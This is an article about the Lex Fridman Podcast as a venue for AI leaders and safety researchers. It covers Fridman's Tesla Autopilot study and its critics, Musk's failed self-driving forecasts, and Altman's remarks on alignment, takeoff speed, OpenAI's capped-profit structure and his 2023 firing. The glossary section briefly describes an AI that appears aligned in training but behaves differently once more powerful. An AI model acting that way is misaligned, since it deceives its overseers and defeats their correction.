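# The Lex Fridman Podcast as a venue for AI lab leaders, safety researchers and skeptics

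## The podcast, its host and its audience

The Lex Fridman Podcast is an interview show on YouTube and the main podcast services. Its host, Lex Fridman, is a computer scientist with a research post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he usually talks with a single guest for two hours or more. He started the show in 2018 as a series about artificial intelligence (AI) and later widened it to history, politics, sport, physics and many other subjects, but AI is still a regular topic. His guests have included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, as well as researchers who expect AI to kill everyone and researchers who think that fear is misplaced. The archive is a large record of these people discussing the dangers of AI at length.

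### From an AI course to a general interview show

Fridman's earlier podcast, *Take It Uneasy*, was his first YouTube series and consisted mostly of conversations with people from the judo world, according to *The Idiot* (2025), Maddy Crowell's profile in the Columbia Journalism Review. The current show began in April 2018. Its first conversations were part of 6.S099, an MIT course on artificial general intelligence, according to *Lex Fridman* (2023), a biographical entry on iiab.live. Fridman originally called the show the Artificial Intelligence Podcast and drew his guests largely from universities. He renamed it after himself in 2020.

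The podcast's viewership was in the thousands until 2019, when Elon Musk gave Fridman an interview after reading his study of drivers using Tesla's Autopilot. CJR credits that interview with raising viewership into the millions and giving Fridman access to Silicon Valley. Technology founders and investors followed, among them Jack Dorsey, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen. Political leaders came later: Benjamin Netanyahu in 2023, Donald Trump two months before the 2024 US election, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Narendra Modi in 2025.

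AI is now the subject of a minority of episodes. The publisher's description on Play Podcasts, a podcast directory, lists AI ninth among 23 subjects. The dated episode list in Summify's *Lex Fridman* is a better measure. It shows 16 numbered episodes released between 13 January and 10 November 2026, five of them with AI in the title. One of the five surveyed the state of the field, one featured the programmer behind the AI agent OpenClaw, one featured Jensen Huang of Nvidia, one dealt with programming, and one dealt with the effect of AI on mathematics. The other eleven covered subjects such as Vikings, the Byzantine Empire, guitarists and the war in Ukraine. Many people who hear an AI executive on the show presumably follow it for other subjects, and may know little about the disputes in the field.

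### Audience, output and length

The YouTube channel had 5.08 million subscribers on 1 December 2026, according to *Lex Fridman* (2026), a statistics page from CreatorDB, which tracks social media accounts. Fridman also had 1.25 million followers on Instagram and about 709,000 on TikTok. The YouTube channel grew quickly for a time after early 2024, when it had 3.6 million subscribers, but growth has since slowed. It gained about 40,000 subscribers in the 90 days before the count.

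These numbers are a rough guide to how many people hear an interview. They leave out anyone who listens only through Apple or Spotify, and they include people who subscribed years ago and no longer watch. CJR put the total views of Fridman's videos at close to a billion in late 2025 and noted that he has more subscribers than the Washington Post. That comparison somewhat overstates his audience, since YouTube subscriptions are free. But even if his actual audience is much smaller than these figures suggest, an AI executive reaches far more people by talking to Fridman than by publishing a technical report.

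Episode 504, on the war in Ukraine, came out on 10 November 2026. New episodes have become less frequent. The directory Play Podcasts counted 104 in 2021, while 2026 had 16 up to that release. In May 2026 Play Podcasts reported a median length of 2 hours 28 minutes, with most episodes running between 1 hour 46 minutes and 3 hours 10 minutes. Some technical conversations are much longer. An early 2025 episode on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with the analysts Dylan Patel and Nathan Lambert, runs past five hours, and a May 2026 episode on the video software FFmpeg lasts 4 hours 23 minutes.

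### Fridman's training and his position at MIT

Fridman was born in 1983 in Tajikistan, then part of the Soviet Union, and grew up in Moscow. His family moved to the Chicago suburbs when he was about eleven and later to Philadelphia, where his father, a plasma physicist, became a professor at Drexel University. Fridman earned all his degrees at Drexel, including a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering in 2014. His dissertation was on active authentication, which means verifying who is using a computer or phone by how they type, move the mouse or handle the device.

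Fridman joined MIT in 2015, and his role there since then is disputed, partly because of factual errors. *The Lex Fridman podcast* (Broderick, 2020), an article for a student newspaper in Galway, called him an MIT graduate, but he is neither a graduate of MIT nor a professor there. In 2023, Business Insider portrayed him as playing up his MIT credentials to gain access to guests.

MIT's press office told CJR that Fridman has been affiliated with the institute since 2015 and is a research scientist at its Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS). The laboratory's staff list, *Research Staff*, gives him the same title. Research scientists at MIT are research staff and do not hold faculty positions.

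On his page on an MIT website, *Lex Fridman*, Fridman describes himself as "Research Scientist, MIT, 2015 - current (2025)". According to CJR, he arrived as a postdoctoral associate at the Center for Transportation & Logistics and later became a research scientist. He moved to an unpaid role in 2019, after the Autopilot study, and had joined LIDS by 2022. By early 2024 he was living in Texas, but MIT was paying him and he was regularly on campus. He therefore has a real connection with MIT, though the line on his page simplifies its history.

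The content of Fridman's research probably matters more for the interviews than his title. The papers on his MIT page deal mainly with drivers, biometric identification and wireless networks. One of them, on what six seconds of a driver's glances can predict, won a best paper award in 2017 at CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers. The paper closest to AI safety, *Arguing Machines*, proposes a way for humans to supervise an opaque AI system that makes life-critical decisions, and tests it on image classification and on steering data from Tesla cars. None of the listed papers is about language models or controlling systems more capable than people. Fridman has built machine-learning systems and can follow a technical answer, but he is a well-informed outsider on the questions that divide his AI guests.

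### How an episode runs

Fridman wears a black suit, sits across a table from the guest and lets the guest talk. He often opens with a basic question, such as "What is socialism?" or "What is existentialism?" CJR describes him as steering conversations without pushing them and seldom challenging guests' claims. Critics call these softball interviews, meaning that the questions put no pressure on the guest.

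When Fridman does stay on a point, he may be more interested in the person than in the claim. Near the end of their November 2023 conversation, Musk told him "My mind is a storm" and said that most people would not want to be him. Fridman waited, then asked how he was doing. The question was a kind of follow-up, and it drew out a side of Musk that a reporter might have missed. A follow-up in the stricter sense tests the answer the guest has just given, for instance by asking what evidence would show it was wrong.

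Some subjects recur regardless of the guest. The administrator of a Facebook fan group listed them for CJR as love, the meaning and purpose of life, mortality, beauty and advice for young people. They also appear in chapter titles. The episode with the prime minister of India has a chapter on advice for young people, and the episode with the investor Marc Andreessen ends with one on God and humanity.

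Those chapter titles come from the show notes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which divide each conversation into timestamped parts and usually link to a transcript. The timestamps show how much of a long episode goes to a given subject, which can be surprisingly little. In the five-hour DeepSeek episode, the chapter on when AGI will arrive lasts about nine and a half minutes. In Andreessen's episode, which runs nearly four hours, the chapter on the AI race lasts just under nine minutes. These figures are rough because guests return to a theme outside its own chapter, but the length of an episode is a poor guide to how closely Fridman examined any one claim in it.

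Fridman warns in a standard notice that the podcast's transcripts are human-generated and may contain errors. Some episodes have no transcript; the notes for a 2025 conversation with the programmer ThePrimeagen, for example, link to none. Transcripts of many earlier episodes are available in *Lexicap*, a collection that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made by downloading the audio from YouTube and running it through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Whisper is good but makes mistakes with names, such as "Tagmark" for Tegmark and "Freedman" for Fridman. The captions also don't identify the speaker, which is a larger problem for anyone trying to work out whether the host or the guest put forward an idea.

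### Fridman on his own method

Fridman declined to speak to CJR or its fact-checker, so any account of his method relies on what he has told his own audience and friendly hosts. He has told listeners that he is "not a journalist nor a documentary filmmaker" but a fellow human being who sometimes brings a camera. In an episode with the Harvard philosopher Sean Kelly, he compared himself to the hero of Dostoyevsky's novel *The Idiot*, a guileless prince whom worldly people take for a fool.

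Fridman uses the word "empathy" most often to describe what he is attempting. In his introduction to episode 167, with Saagar Enjeti, he said that he tries to learn "without ego and with empathy" and that he has no agenda beyond hoping to add love to the world. Four episodes earlier, when introducing his conversation with Eric Weinstein, he asked listeners to keep an open mind when he touches difficult topics. He said that he would take risks and make mistakes in conversation, and that he prefers to assume good in people.

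Fridman also presents preparation as part of the craft. The Zelenskyy episode ends with him talking about his own work, including a chapter of more than eight minutes on "Podcast prep and research process", and he returned to that interview at the end of the next episode. Such preparation is compatible with deference, since a host can study a guest for weeks and still see his job as helping the guest explain himself.

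That assumption of good faith does little harm when the guest is a historian. But an AI executive may have a commercial interest in how the public sees the product's risks, and an interviewer who assumes sincerity gives up one of the ordinary ways of finding out whether that interest has shaped the answer.

Fridman is also openly hopeful about technology. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, a friend, interviewed him on Huberman Lab and, in the notes to that episode, *Dr. Lex Fridman*, summarised Fridman's ambition as a world where robots help people to be the best versions of themselves. In both his research and his podcast, Fridman has treated the relationship between humans and machines as one that could be safe and enjoyable. He therefore starts with a preference about how AI should turn out, although he says he has no agenda, which may be true of party politics.

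### The first AI guests and the vocabulary of the debate

The podcast covered the danger of AI from the beginning. Fridman's first guest was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. When Tegmark returned for episode 155 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Max Tegmark*), Fridman introduced him as outspoken about the long-term existential risks of AI. In the numbered list in Karpathy's collection, the third guest is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks such fears are overblown. The fourth is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI, though his episode is titled simply "Deep Learning" and his public warnings about human extinction came years later. The ninth is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who argues that machines built to pursue fixed objectives are dangerous.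 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought arguments about AI's dangers to a wide readership, appeared in 2020.

These guests and their successors use the same terms, but not always with the same meanings. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Guests differ widely on how capable AI must be to count as AGI, so a predicted date means little without the guest's definition. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything.

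Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The worry is that a system may appear to do so during training and testing, then behave differently once it has more power or meets a situation nobody foresaw. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their estimate of the chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe. It is a personal belief rather than a measurement, and two people who give the same figure may have different outcomes or time spans in mind.

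Most of the AI systems that guests discuss from 2023 onward are large language models, which are trained to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and, more recently, to work through problems and carry out tasks. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Supporters of open weights say they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Opponents reply that a developer cannot recall a model once it is public, and that users can remove its safeguards.

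Fridman often asks guests to steelman the views of people they disagree with. The term, which is also used in discussions of AI, means stating a view in its strongest form, usually before arguing against it. The answer can show whether a guest understands the other side, but the guest also decides how strong to make the objection and when to drop it.

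## Elon Musk and the Tesla Autopilot study

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, first appeared on the podcast in April 2019, in its eighteenth episode. In the introduction to that episode, *Elon Musk*, Fridman says Tesla's team offered him the interview after his MIT group released a paper on drivers who use Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He accepted and had full control over the questions and what to publish, and he says he cut nothing of substance. He and Musk had never spoken before.

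Fridman already had some access to Silicon Valley before this interview, although CJR treats it as the one that gave him that access. Karpathy's collection lists Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as the eighth guest, Kyle Vogt of the self-driving company Cruise as the fourteenth, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, immediately before Musk. Musk's visit probably did more to increase the audience than to give Fridman access directly, although a large audience is itself a reason for executives to accept an invitation.

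### What the study measured

Supervising a machine that rarely fails is tiring, and people tend to do it badly. NASA researchers studying automated cockpits found that pilots had more trouble monitoring the automation as it became more reliable, according to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*. Researchers call this loss of attention the vigilance decrement. Fridman and his co-authors looked for it among Tesla drivers in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019).

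The team filmed drivers with cameras inside their cars and matched the video with vehicle data. According to extracts from the paper in a thread on a Tesla owners' forum, *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*, the dataset covered 21 cars, 16 with the first version of the Autopilot hardware and five with the second. The cars travelled 323,384 miles, including 112,427 (34.8%) on Autopilot.

The researchers then examined 18,928 disengagements, the moments when Autopilot stopped driving. Annotators marked those that involved a "tricky situation", roughly one that could have led to a crash, and judged whether the driver had anticipated it or reacted in time. Several people annotated each of the 8,729 tricky situations until they agreed. *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, breaks down a slightly lower total of 8,682. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these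 cases and reacted quickly in 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were labeled "other", and no case was labeled a slow or missed response. The researchers concluded that these drivers did not appear to trust Autopilot so much that they supervised it significantly worse.

The researchers suggested two reasons why drivers stayed attentive. Drivers had explored the system's limits by trying it on many kinds of road, and the system was imperfect enough to keep them alert, with a tricky disengagement every 9.2 miles on average. The researchers thought the second reason might well be more important. If so, the result applies to drivers supervising a mediocre system, and attention could fall as Autopilot improved. CJR's summary of the study, that people do not become distracted in semi-automated cars, therefore goes well beyond the paper.

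### Objections to the study

The study's most serious limitation, which its authors acknowledged, is that it looked only at disengagements, so a driver who missed a hazard and never took over did not appear in the results. It also excluded driving after dark. The omitted cases are the most likely to contain slow or missed responses, so the finding that there were none is much less reassuring.

The sample was also too small to show much about rare failures. Zero failures in 8,729 cases is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about one in 2,900. At one tricky situation every 9.2 miles, that would allow a late or missed response about every 27,000 miles. The paper put Autopilot driving by all Tesla owners at a billion miles, which at that rate would mean about 37,000 lapses. This is an upper limit, and the real number may be far lower, but the data cannot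 show whether it is. The paper itself warned against inferring safety directly from its findings.

Edward Niedermeyer made the broadest case against the study in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*. The wider MIT project behind the paper recruited Tesla owners through flyers, social networks and online forums, including some with a strongly pro-Tesla culture. It screened the criminal and driving records of people who borrowed MIT's own cars, and trained them more thoroughly than ordinary buyers. Niedermeyer argued that these volunteers would drive carefully because they were on camera, and that some probably owned Tesla stock. The sampling problem is real, but his account of their motives is conjecture. He also complained that the study did not test the concerns that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US crash investigator, raised after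 Josh Brown died in a Tesla on Autopilot. The board had criticised the lack of firm limits on where Autopilot would operate and of a system to monitor the driver.

The paper had not been peer reviewed. When Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, suggested that Fridman seek peer review, he blocked her on Twitter, according to The Drive. Niedermeyer disclosed that Fridman had blocked him too. Niedermeyer did not give Fridman space to respond in the article but offered to publish a reply.

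The authors came closest to an answer in the paper's caveats, where they accepted that the results might not apply to other drivers or later versions of Autopilot, and that a careless minority could cancel out the good behaviour of the rest across the fleet. Musk, however, quoted the paper selectively on Twitter, and the news site Teslarati told readers that the data came from more than a billion miles of driving, thousands of times the 112,427 Autopilot miles in the dataset.

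Other MIT researchers kept studying the question. *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) examined the moments when drivers take back control. A later analysis by the same group, which InsideEVs reported, used eye-glance data from 290 such moments and found that drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on. This makes it harder to claim that Autopilot leaves attention unchanged, though it does not flatly contradict the earlier paper, since a driver can look away more often and still take over in time.

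The Deep Dive's *Breaking Down The Hate On Lex Fridman* cites a Business Insider report that the study and another Tesla-related study later disappeared from MIT's website without explanation. The removal could reflect doubts about the work or just a change to the site, and on its own it is poor evidence of either.

### The argument over driver monitoring

In his introduction to the first interview, Fridman said that he and Musk had disagreed about using cameras to watch the driver. Fridman thought the cameras would probably improve safety in both the short and the long term. Musk thought Autopilot would soon be so good that the driver's attention would hardly matter.

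Fridman described his results to Musk and raised the criticism that a small minority of drivers might become less vigilant. Musk replied that the system was improving so fast that the question would soon be moot. He compared a driver who intervenes to an elevator operator with a lever, whom nobody would want today. He predicted that human intervention would make the car less safe, perhaps by the end of 2019, and said, "I'd be shocked if it's not next year". Fridman called this "a really powerful statement" and asked whether driver monitoring might still bring some benefit. Musk said it made sense only if the system was no more reliable than a human driver.

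Fridman followed up but didn't challenge the forecast. He never asked what crash data supported it, or what would happen during the years when Autopilot worked well enough to make drivers inattentive but still needed their supervision. His own paper led directly to that second question. He pressed Musk harder about hackers who had fooled Autopilot with doctored images. When Musk said the problem was solvable, Fridman asked him to explain "the confidence behind that answer."

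In the second interview, *Elon Musk* (episode 49), the disagreement took up only one question. Fridman asked whether Tesla still had no driver sensing, and Musk said it sensed torque on the steering wheel. Fridman agreed and moved on to the car's karaoke feature, remarking that singing is good for a driver's attention.

### What became of the self-driving forecasts

Musk also said in April 2019 that Tesla would need to detect hands on the wheel for at least another six months or so. He said the cars then in production had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving, and that a Tesla bought that day would gain value. The claim about value was close to a sales pitch. Fridman called it a really important statement and asked how hard the remaining software would be.

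Some Tesla owners were more sceptical. In the thread *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*, one member laughed at the six-month estimate. Another replied that there was a growing list of things Musk had expected within six months. He recalled that on 1 November 2018, an improved version of Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner, was supposed to be six weeks away. Fridman could have asked Musk about these earlier predictions but did not.

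Musk's third interview on the podcast, in 2021 (episode 252), shows that his 2019 forecast failed. He said that self-driving had turned out to be far harder than he expected. He thought it "quite likely" that Tesla would in 2022 reach level four, where the car needs no human supervision within set conditions. He also expected the system's accident rate to fall below an average driver's that year. If the system was still less safe than a human driver at the end of 2021, human intervention cannot generally have been making it more dangerous in 2020. After Musk gave the new date, Fridman asked what the solution would look like and did not bring up the 2019 forecast.

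The forecast for 2022 also proved too optimistic. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla*, a later report on a driver who napped at the wheel, still classed Tesla's system as level two, which requires the driver to watch the road throughout. It noted that many drivers overestimate such systems and that drivers still had to step in regularly in tests by the motoring organisation AAA. Fridman's position on the need to keep drivers attentive has held up better than Musk's.

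### AI as a danger, OpenAI and xAI

Musk's broader warnings about AI began in the first interview. He said that AGI still needed a few key ideas but would arrive very quickly, and that people would then have to decide what to do, "if we even have that choice". He defined AGI only by contrasting it with the narrow AI that recognises a lane line. Fridman did not ask what Musk meant by losing the choice.

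Musk said more in the second interview, after Fridman offered him three ways to escape harm from AI: safety research, settling other planets, and merging with AI. Musk said that AI safety lacked investment and called for a government agency to oversee AI, as other agencies oversee food, drugs and aircraft. He worried that regulators usually act only after a disaster, and gave the example of carmakers who fought seatbelts for years while people died. Fridman didn't raise the parallel with Tesla's resistance to driver monitoring or ask what the agency should be able to forbid.

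Fridman instead turned to Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Musk argued that people could not outthink a digital superintelligence and might have to join it, so a working brain interface should arrive before superintelligence or soon after. He said the chance of this working was above zero and rising, but he gave no probability of catastrophe, and Fridman did not ask for one. In Musk's account, the danger of AI is also the main reason to build his product. Fridman should have asked about that commercial interest, though it does not make the danger unreal.

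By the fourth interview, Musk was competing in AI himself. Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #400 (2023)* dates the interview to 9 November 2023, soon after his company xAI launched the chatbot Grok. Early in the podcast's official *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Fridman jokes that Grok has approved his first question. He later mentions Musk's warnings about AGI, but only to ask whether nuclear war now worries Musk more. Musk considers the current probability of nuclear war quite low, and says that threats to civilisation should take priority over local tragedies.

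Musk objects to OpenAI both on principle and as a rival. He says he provided almost all of its early funding, about $40 million, and helped recruit its leading scientist, Ilya Sutskever, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Elon Musk Wants to Open Source Grok*. He objects that OpenAI was named for open source but became closed and profit-seeking, which he calls "not good karma". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives a different account. The dispute reached court in April 2026, and Musk presented himself there as a defender of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI countered that he had accepted a for-profit structure when he expected to control it.

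### Favour between host and guest

Fridman's paper pleased Musk, Tesla offered an interview, and the interview greatly increased Fridman's audience. Musk came back at least four times, most recently in 2024. Fridman opened their third conversation by thanking Musk for giving the world hope, and Musk went on to say that Autopilot was where the two had "first like connected".

The Drive suggested that the researchers had set out to reach a result Tesla would like, partly because Fridman described his goal as driving that is both safe and enjoyable. That wording is weak evidence, since someone with the same goal could equally look for Autopilot's failures. His team had also been collecting video for more than three years, which makes it less likely that he produced the study to win an interview. Fridman stated in 2019 that Tesla had never funded his research and that he had never owned its cars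 or stock. He later interviewed people from Tesla's competitors, including Chris Urmson of Aurora and Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo.

Musk may still have influenced Fridman in a subtler way. Their first interview enlarged Fridman's audience, which gave him a reason, conscious or not, to keep Musk comfortable. But Fridman had already expressed deep respect for Musk's engineering in his introduction to that interview, before its release brought him new listeners.

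## Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2023 and 2024

Sam Altman gave Fridman two long interviews about a year apart. In the first, episode 367, he explained how OpenAI meant to build AGI without causing a disaster. By the second, episode 419 in March 2024, the company's board had fired him and taken him back, and Fridman asked about that first.

Fridman released the first interview, almost two and a half hours long, on 25 March 2023, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *#367* (2023). He and Altman recorded it six days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. In his introduction, printed in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Fridman said that superintelligence could destroy human civilisation, intentionally or not. He also said he was honoured to know many people at OpenAI, and named six of them.

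### "Some chance" that AI kills everyone

Fridman asked Altman to steelman Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AI will probably kill everyone because a superintelligent system is almost impossible to keep aligned, and to say how far he disagreed. Altman replied that "there's some chance of that" and that people had to treat the danger as real or they would not work hard enough on it. He gave no number, and Fridman did not ask for one. "Some chance" could mean one in a thousand or one in three, which would call for very different policies.

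Altman did not really attempt the steelman. He recommended a blog post by Yudkowsky that he called well reasoned, though he disagreed with much of it. He also said some of Yudkowsky's other work had significant logical flaws. Fridman did not press him, so listeners did not hear what the argument or the flaws were.

Altman himself objected that many predictions about AI had turned out wrong, including predictions about which safety problems would be hard. Researchers did much of the founding work on AI safety before they believed in deep learning, let alone language models, and he thought the field had not revised its views enough since. The only way he knew to solve such a problem was to learn early, improve step by step and limit how many things people must get right on the first attempt.

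The point about outdated theory is fair. But Yudkowsky worries that the first serious failure of a superintelligent system would leave nobody to learn from it. On that view, a single situation that must be handled correctly on the first attempt is enough for disaster. Altman spoke only of limiting such situations, and Fridman could have asked which ones would remain. Instead, Fridman said he had seen time and again how releasing and testing a technology improves people's understanding of it.

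Altman was more forthcoming about what OpenAI could not do. He said that nobody had yet found a way to align a very powerful system. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two answers from a model and developers use those choices to train it further. He thought RLHF worked for models of GPT-4's size, and noted that it did as much to make them useful as to make them safe.

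Altman called GPT-4 the most capable and most aligned model OpenAI had released. The company had finished training it the previous summer and then spent months on safety tests, some of them run by outsiders. He also said he wanted alignment to improve faster than the models' capabilities. That goal is sensible, but it means little without a way to measure alignment, a problem Fridman did not raise.

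When Fridman asked how AGI might go wrong, Altman said it would be "crazy not to be a little bit afraid". His current worries, though, were disinformation and economic shocks on a scale nobody had prepared for, both of which could happen without superintelligence.

### Early AGI with a slow takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Fridman said that a takeoff lasting only days had become a more serious concern for him since ChatGPT. Altman responded by asking him to combine two uncertainties, when the takeoff starts (next year or in 20 years, for example) and how long it lasts (one year or ten, for example).

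| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts soon** | Little time to prepare, but people can adjust as AI improves. Altman's preference. | Little time to prepare and little time to react. |
| **Starts much later** | Time to prepare and time to adjust, though Altman thinks a late start makes a slow takeoff harder to get. | Long preparation, then a sudden change. |

Fridman said that starting now felt safer, and Altman agreed. He called an early start with a slow takeoff "the most likely good world" and said OpenAI weighted its decisions towards it. He was very afraid of fast takeoffs.

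A 20-year delay would give alignment researchers 20 more years, but Altman had given a reason for preferring an early start a month before, in his essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Developers cannot scale AGI up very quickly if it arrives while computing power is still scarce, whereas after decades of chip manufacturing the hardware would already exist and progress could be sudden. Researchers call this a compute overhang. Altman did not explain this on the podcast, and Fridman, who had already agreed with him, didn't ask.

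The argument depends on chips staying fairly scarce, and Altman has worked to make them plentiful. In the second interview he denied having said that he was raising $7 trillion for chips, but he said the world should invest heavily in producing much more computing power. He could answer that chips already in use leave no idle stock for a sudden jump. Fridman next asked about energy, so the tension between the two positions never came up.

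A few minutes later Altman repeated that a short timeline and a slow takeoff were safest, and said he wanted to make sure the takeoff was slow. He did not say how one company could do that. He had just told Fridman that competition might lead to an arms race and he already felt some pressure from it.

OpenAI's more recent statements make a slow takeoff look less assured, though they don't show that a fast one has begun. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the leading models' capabilities as "rapidly accelerating". The same year, OpenAI reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had urged "extreme caution" over the rise of machine intelligence and the possibility that AI will improve itself.

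### Releasing models early

Altman's hope for a slow takeoff was also why he wanted to release models while they were weak. He told Fridman it would be scary to have nothing for years "and then drop a super powerful AGI all at once on the world". Early releases would give governments and other institutions time to adapt. They would also let millions of users find faults that OpenAI's testers had missed, so the company could make its mistakes "while the stakes are low".

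Altman acknowledged that many AI safety researchers thought this approach was really bad, but did not give their reasons. One common objection is that each release shows competitors what is possible and draws more money into the race. Fridman asked instead whether OpenAI could pull a model back once people were misusing it. Altman said it could by switching off access, which works as long as the model runs only on computers that OpenAI controls.

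In the second interview, Fridman said that progress in AI looked to him like a series of leaps. Altman replied that it felt continuous from inside OpenAI, which published each version to avoid shocking people. He conceded that if people like Fridman still saw leaps, OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and perhaps should release GPT-5 differently. Fridman suggested calling the next versions 4.71 and 4.72.

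### The capped profit: eight questions in a row

Fridman's closest questioning in either interview was about money. He asked how OpenAI would keep putting safety first while Google, Apple, Meta and smaller companies competed with it. Altman said others would take shortcuts and OpenAI would not. When Fridman asked how OpenAI would then out-compete them, Altman answered that it didn't have to, because the world would have many AGIs and because OpenAI's unusual structure removed the incentive to "capture unlimited value". He said he worried about the people who did have that incentive.

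Fridman asked Altman to describe OpenAI's corporate structure and its pros and cons. Altman said OpenAI had started as a nonprofit but could not raise enough capital that way, so it created a subsidiary in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. Anything above the limit went to the nonprofit, which kept voting control and could cancel the investors' equity. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their money, and later investors had much lower caps.

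Fridman then asked Altman to elaborate on his earlier comment that he worried about uncapped companies. He observed that AGI could make far more than 100 times the investment, and Altman replied, "For sure." Fridman asked how OpenAI could compete in such a world. Altman said it could not control other companies, but he thought "the better angels" would win out. When Fridman asked him to elaborate, Altman admitted to being a little afraid of the incentives of capitalism. He mentioned what was presumably the Moloch problem ("mollusk" in the transcript), in which competition pushes everyone towards a result none of them wants, but he said that no one wanted to destroy the world.

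Fridman asked Altman whether power might corrupt him. Altman replied "For sure" and said decisions about AGI should become more democratic over time. He added that he neither had nor wanted special voting power over OpenAI.

When Fridman pointed out that AGI would carry a lot of power, Altman asked Fridman how he thought OpenAI was doing. Fridman praised its transparency but said it could be more open. Altman asked whether OpenAI should release GPT-4 for anyone to run. Fridman said no, because he knew people at OpenAI. When Altman asked why that mattered, Fridman said they were good people.

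Altman's question was good, but it was a poor answer. Fridman had just spent several minutes establishing that the industry's incentives were dangerous even for people who meant well. He had not asked whether OpenAI could change its structure once the cap became inconvenient.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit, and abolished the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the corporation's directors, so it still has formal control. Its shares may be worth more than a claim on profits above a distant cap. But investors can now earn without limit, which makes OpenAI one of the companies to worry about by the standard Altman gave Fridman in 2023. OpenAI is also preparing for an expected stock market listing,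 according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### The board crisis, from Altman's side

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days. Fridman spent more than 20 minutes of the second interview on these events and their aftermath, according to the timestamps in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*.

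Altman mostly described how his firing had felt. He called it the most painful professional experience of his life, and compared reading the messages of support to reading his own eulogy. By Friday night he had accepted the decision and was excited about starting a small research effort. On Saturday morning two directors phoned to discuss his return. He spent the weekend hearing that a deal was nearly done, and reached his lowest point on Sunday evening, when the board appointed a new interim chief executive.

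Altman attributed his firing to the board's weaknesses. He described the directors as well-meaning people who had made a poor decision under pressure. He said the board had shrunk from nine members to six because the directors could not agree on whom to add, and that few of them had much experience on boards. Because OpenAI was a nonprofit, he said, they answered only to themselves.

Fridman asked how carefully the directors had deliberated, whether they had too much power, and what the new board would fix. He did not ask what the old directors thought Altman had been less than candid about, or whether they were right. He also never mentioned the law firm WilmerHale, which had finished its review of the firing that month. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or finances, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

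Three of the four directors who voted to fire Altman have since given their side. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She also said that employees had been afraid to oppose him and had heard that the company would collapse without him. Altman remembered the weekend of his firing as an outpouring of love. Bret Taylor, the new chair of the board, responded to Toner by citing WilmerHale's conclusions.

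That month, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, wrote in The Economist that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, gave the third account when he testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had written the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. For at least a year, he had considered removing Altman.

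Sutskever said that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. In the interview, Fridman had asked Altman what he admired about her.

Sutskever also testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, which supports part of what Altman told Fridman. The weaknesses Altman listed are probably real. They help explain why the firing failed, but explain little about why four people wanted it. The testimony came after Fridman's interview with Altman, but Fridman could have quoted the board's complaint, which had been public for four months.

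### The questions about Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever was the most natural starting point for that complaint. He had voted to fire Altman, then signed the employees' letter calling for his return, and had said almost nothing in public since. Fridman had interviewed him before and knew him a little.

Fridman's first question was whether Sutskever was "being held hostage in a secret nuclear facility". Altman said no. Fridman asked about a regular secret facility, then a nuclear one that was not secret, and Altman said no to both. Fridman then asked seriously about Altman's relationship with Sutskever. Altman said that he loved Sutskever, could say nothing about his plans, and hoped to work with him for the rest of his career.

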